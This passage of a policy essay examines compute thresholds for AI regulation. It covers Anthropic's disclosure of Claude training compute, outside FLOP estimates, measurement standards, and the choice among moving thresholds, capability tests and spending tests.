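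Some AI safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said a law based only on 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

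This weakens Sacks's claim that 10^25 is far below the frontier. Most of the year's Claude models are below ten times that threshold, and may not exceed it at all, yet some of them were among the most capable in the world. Sacks may still be right about the largest training runs, because Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models and Epoch AI estimates xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26.

Sacks's point about small companies doesn't depend on how much compute Claude used. As the cost of 10^25 FLOP falls from about $19 million today, a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies unless the law exempts them. McCandlish describes Anthropic's proposal as covering large developers, so its effect on small companies depends largely on how a bill defines "large" and whether that definition is updated as the industry changes.

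### Why outside estimates were too high

One outside estimate shows how much of such an error can come from the number format. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates AI model sizes from hardware and price data, had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8. That is roughly what 50,000 H100s could do in three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak.

In a discussion of the new figures under backslashN's Shortform (2026), a series of forum posts, Nesov considered a total four times lower. He now guesses that Anthropic trained in a 16-bit format and used computing equivalent to about 25,000 H100s. Each change halves the estimate, so if he is right, the number format accounts for as much of the correction as the amount of hardware.

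Anthropic's announcement doesn't settle the matter because, as Nesov notes, the number format behind its figures is unknown. The total does include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish that backslashN cites. Nesov also thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26.

backslashN worries that the low totals undermine proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A rough calculation supports this concern. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in just under ten months. A datacentre of that size is near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which may be more than 10^26.

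### What measurement standards could fix

Better measurement rules would fix the simplest mistakes. Regulators could define U as model FLOP utilisation and ask developers to report chip-hours, number formats, parameters and tokens processed. They could also require both estimates, with an explanation whenever the two differ by more than a factor of, say, 1.5. This comparison would have caught the problem with Model H, and it would catch a developer that used the sparse peak or counted repeated data only once.

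Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators check developers' reports by seeing whether the two methods agree, alongside protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Agreement is useful evidence because the two methods use inputs from different records. But a developer that wanted to cheat could adjust U until the two totals matched, so regulators would sometimes need to see the logs.

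Standards also have to cover newer kinds of training. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for distillation, synthetic data and training models to reason, and regulatory frameworks often don't count it.

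The formula 6 × P × D leaves out much of this work. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example also generates 20 trillion tokens of practice material during reinforcement learning. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP and raises the total from 0.95 × 10^25 to 1.35 × 10^25, before counting any training on that material. The Commission's guidelines count compute for synthetic data but exclude compute for training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade a model's answers.

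Measurement standards would not resolve the American dispute. If Anthropic's totals are correct, its models needed less compute than outsiders expected, and a more precise count would not bring the totals above 10^26.

### Raising or lowering the line

Regulators can also change the threshold, which addresses the growing number of models that exceed a fixed one but doesn't correct errors in a developer's total. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI similarly concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

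Kumar and Manning also consider a compute threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. They expect a threshold covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. This is close to the number Erben and colleagues have in mind, as they would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Anthropic's disclosure makes one weakness of a moving line more serious. Regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. Suppose the line is set at a tenth of the largest run. If outsiders put that run at 5 × 10^26 but the true figure is a quarter of that, the line will be at 5 × 10^25 instead of 1.25 × 10^25, and the rule will miss every model between the two. With a fixed line, an error in measuring one company's run doesn't change which of the other companies'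 models are covered.

The two reasons for revising a threshold also conflict. Growth in training compute is a reason to raise it, so that the number of covered models stays manageable, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given level of capability takes less compute each year. Regulators therefore have to decide whether the threshold should track the leading companies or a fixed level of danger. Raising it makes sense for tracking the leading companies, but not for holding danger at a fixed level, because it would exempt increasingly capable models.

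### Testing capabilities or spending

Capability tests avoid the problem of algorithmic progress because they measure what a model can do, however little compute it took to train. They are needed for models like Thomson, which a rule based only on the compute of the final training run would not cover. Chen and colleagues report that Thomson performs competitively with recent frontier models in many areas and that its final run cost less than $450,000.

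However, a tester may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and can run a full test only once the model exists. Compute is easier to estimate in advance, so regulators can use it to identify which models to prepare for.

Kaplan discusses a measure that is available earlier, the loss at the end of a model's first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set common limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and it doesn't depend on how anyone counts operations. But as Kaplan notes, it leaves out reinforcement learning. Companies also have to measure their losses on the same text to compare them fairly.

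Spending tests address Sacks's concern about small companies, but the amount depends on which costs the law counts. Thomson's developers put its total cost at about $40 million, including staff, data and experiments. That is at least 89 times the cost of the final run, whereas reasonable estimates of the run's compute differ by far less. Company revenue is easier to verify because auditors already check it. A revenue test would protect startups from the cost of complying, but it would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model.

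The leaked Anthropic bill included a compute threshold, but it would have allowed the government to block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Critics had good reason to question whether those harm limits were too high, but it is sensible to use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look. A 30% error then means some extra paperwork and testing for a developer, or a delay before a regulator examines a borderline model. The same error would be much harder to accept if crossing the compute threshold were enough to get a model banned.
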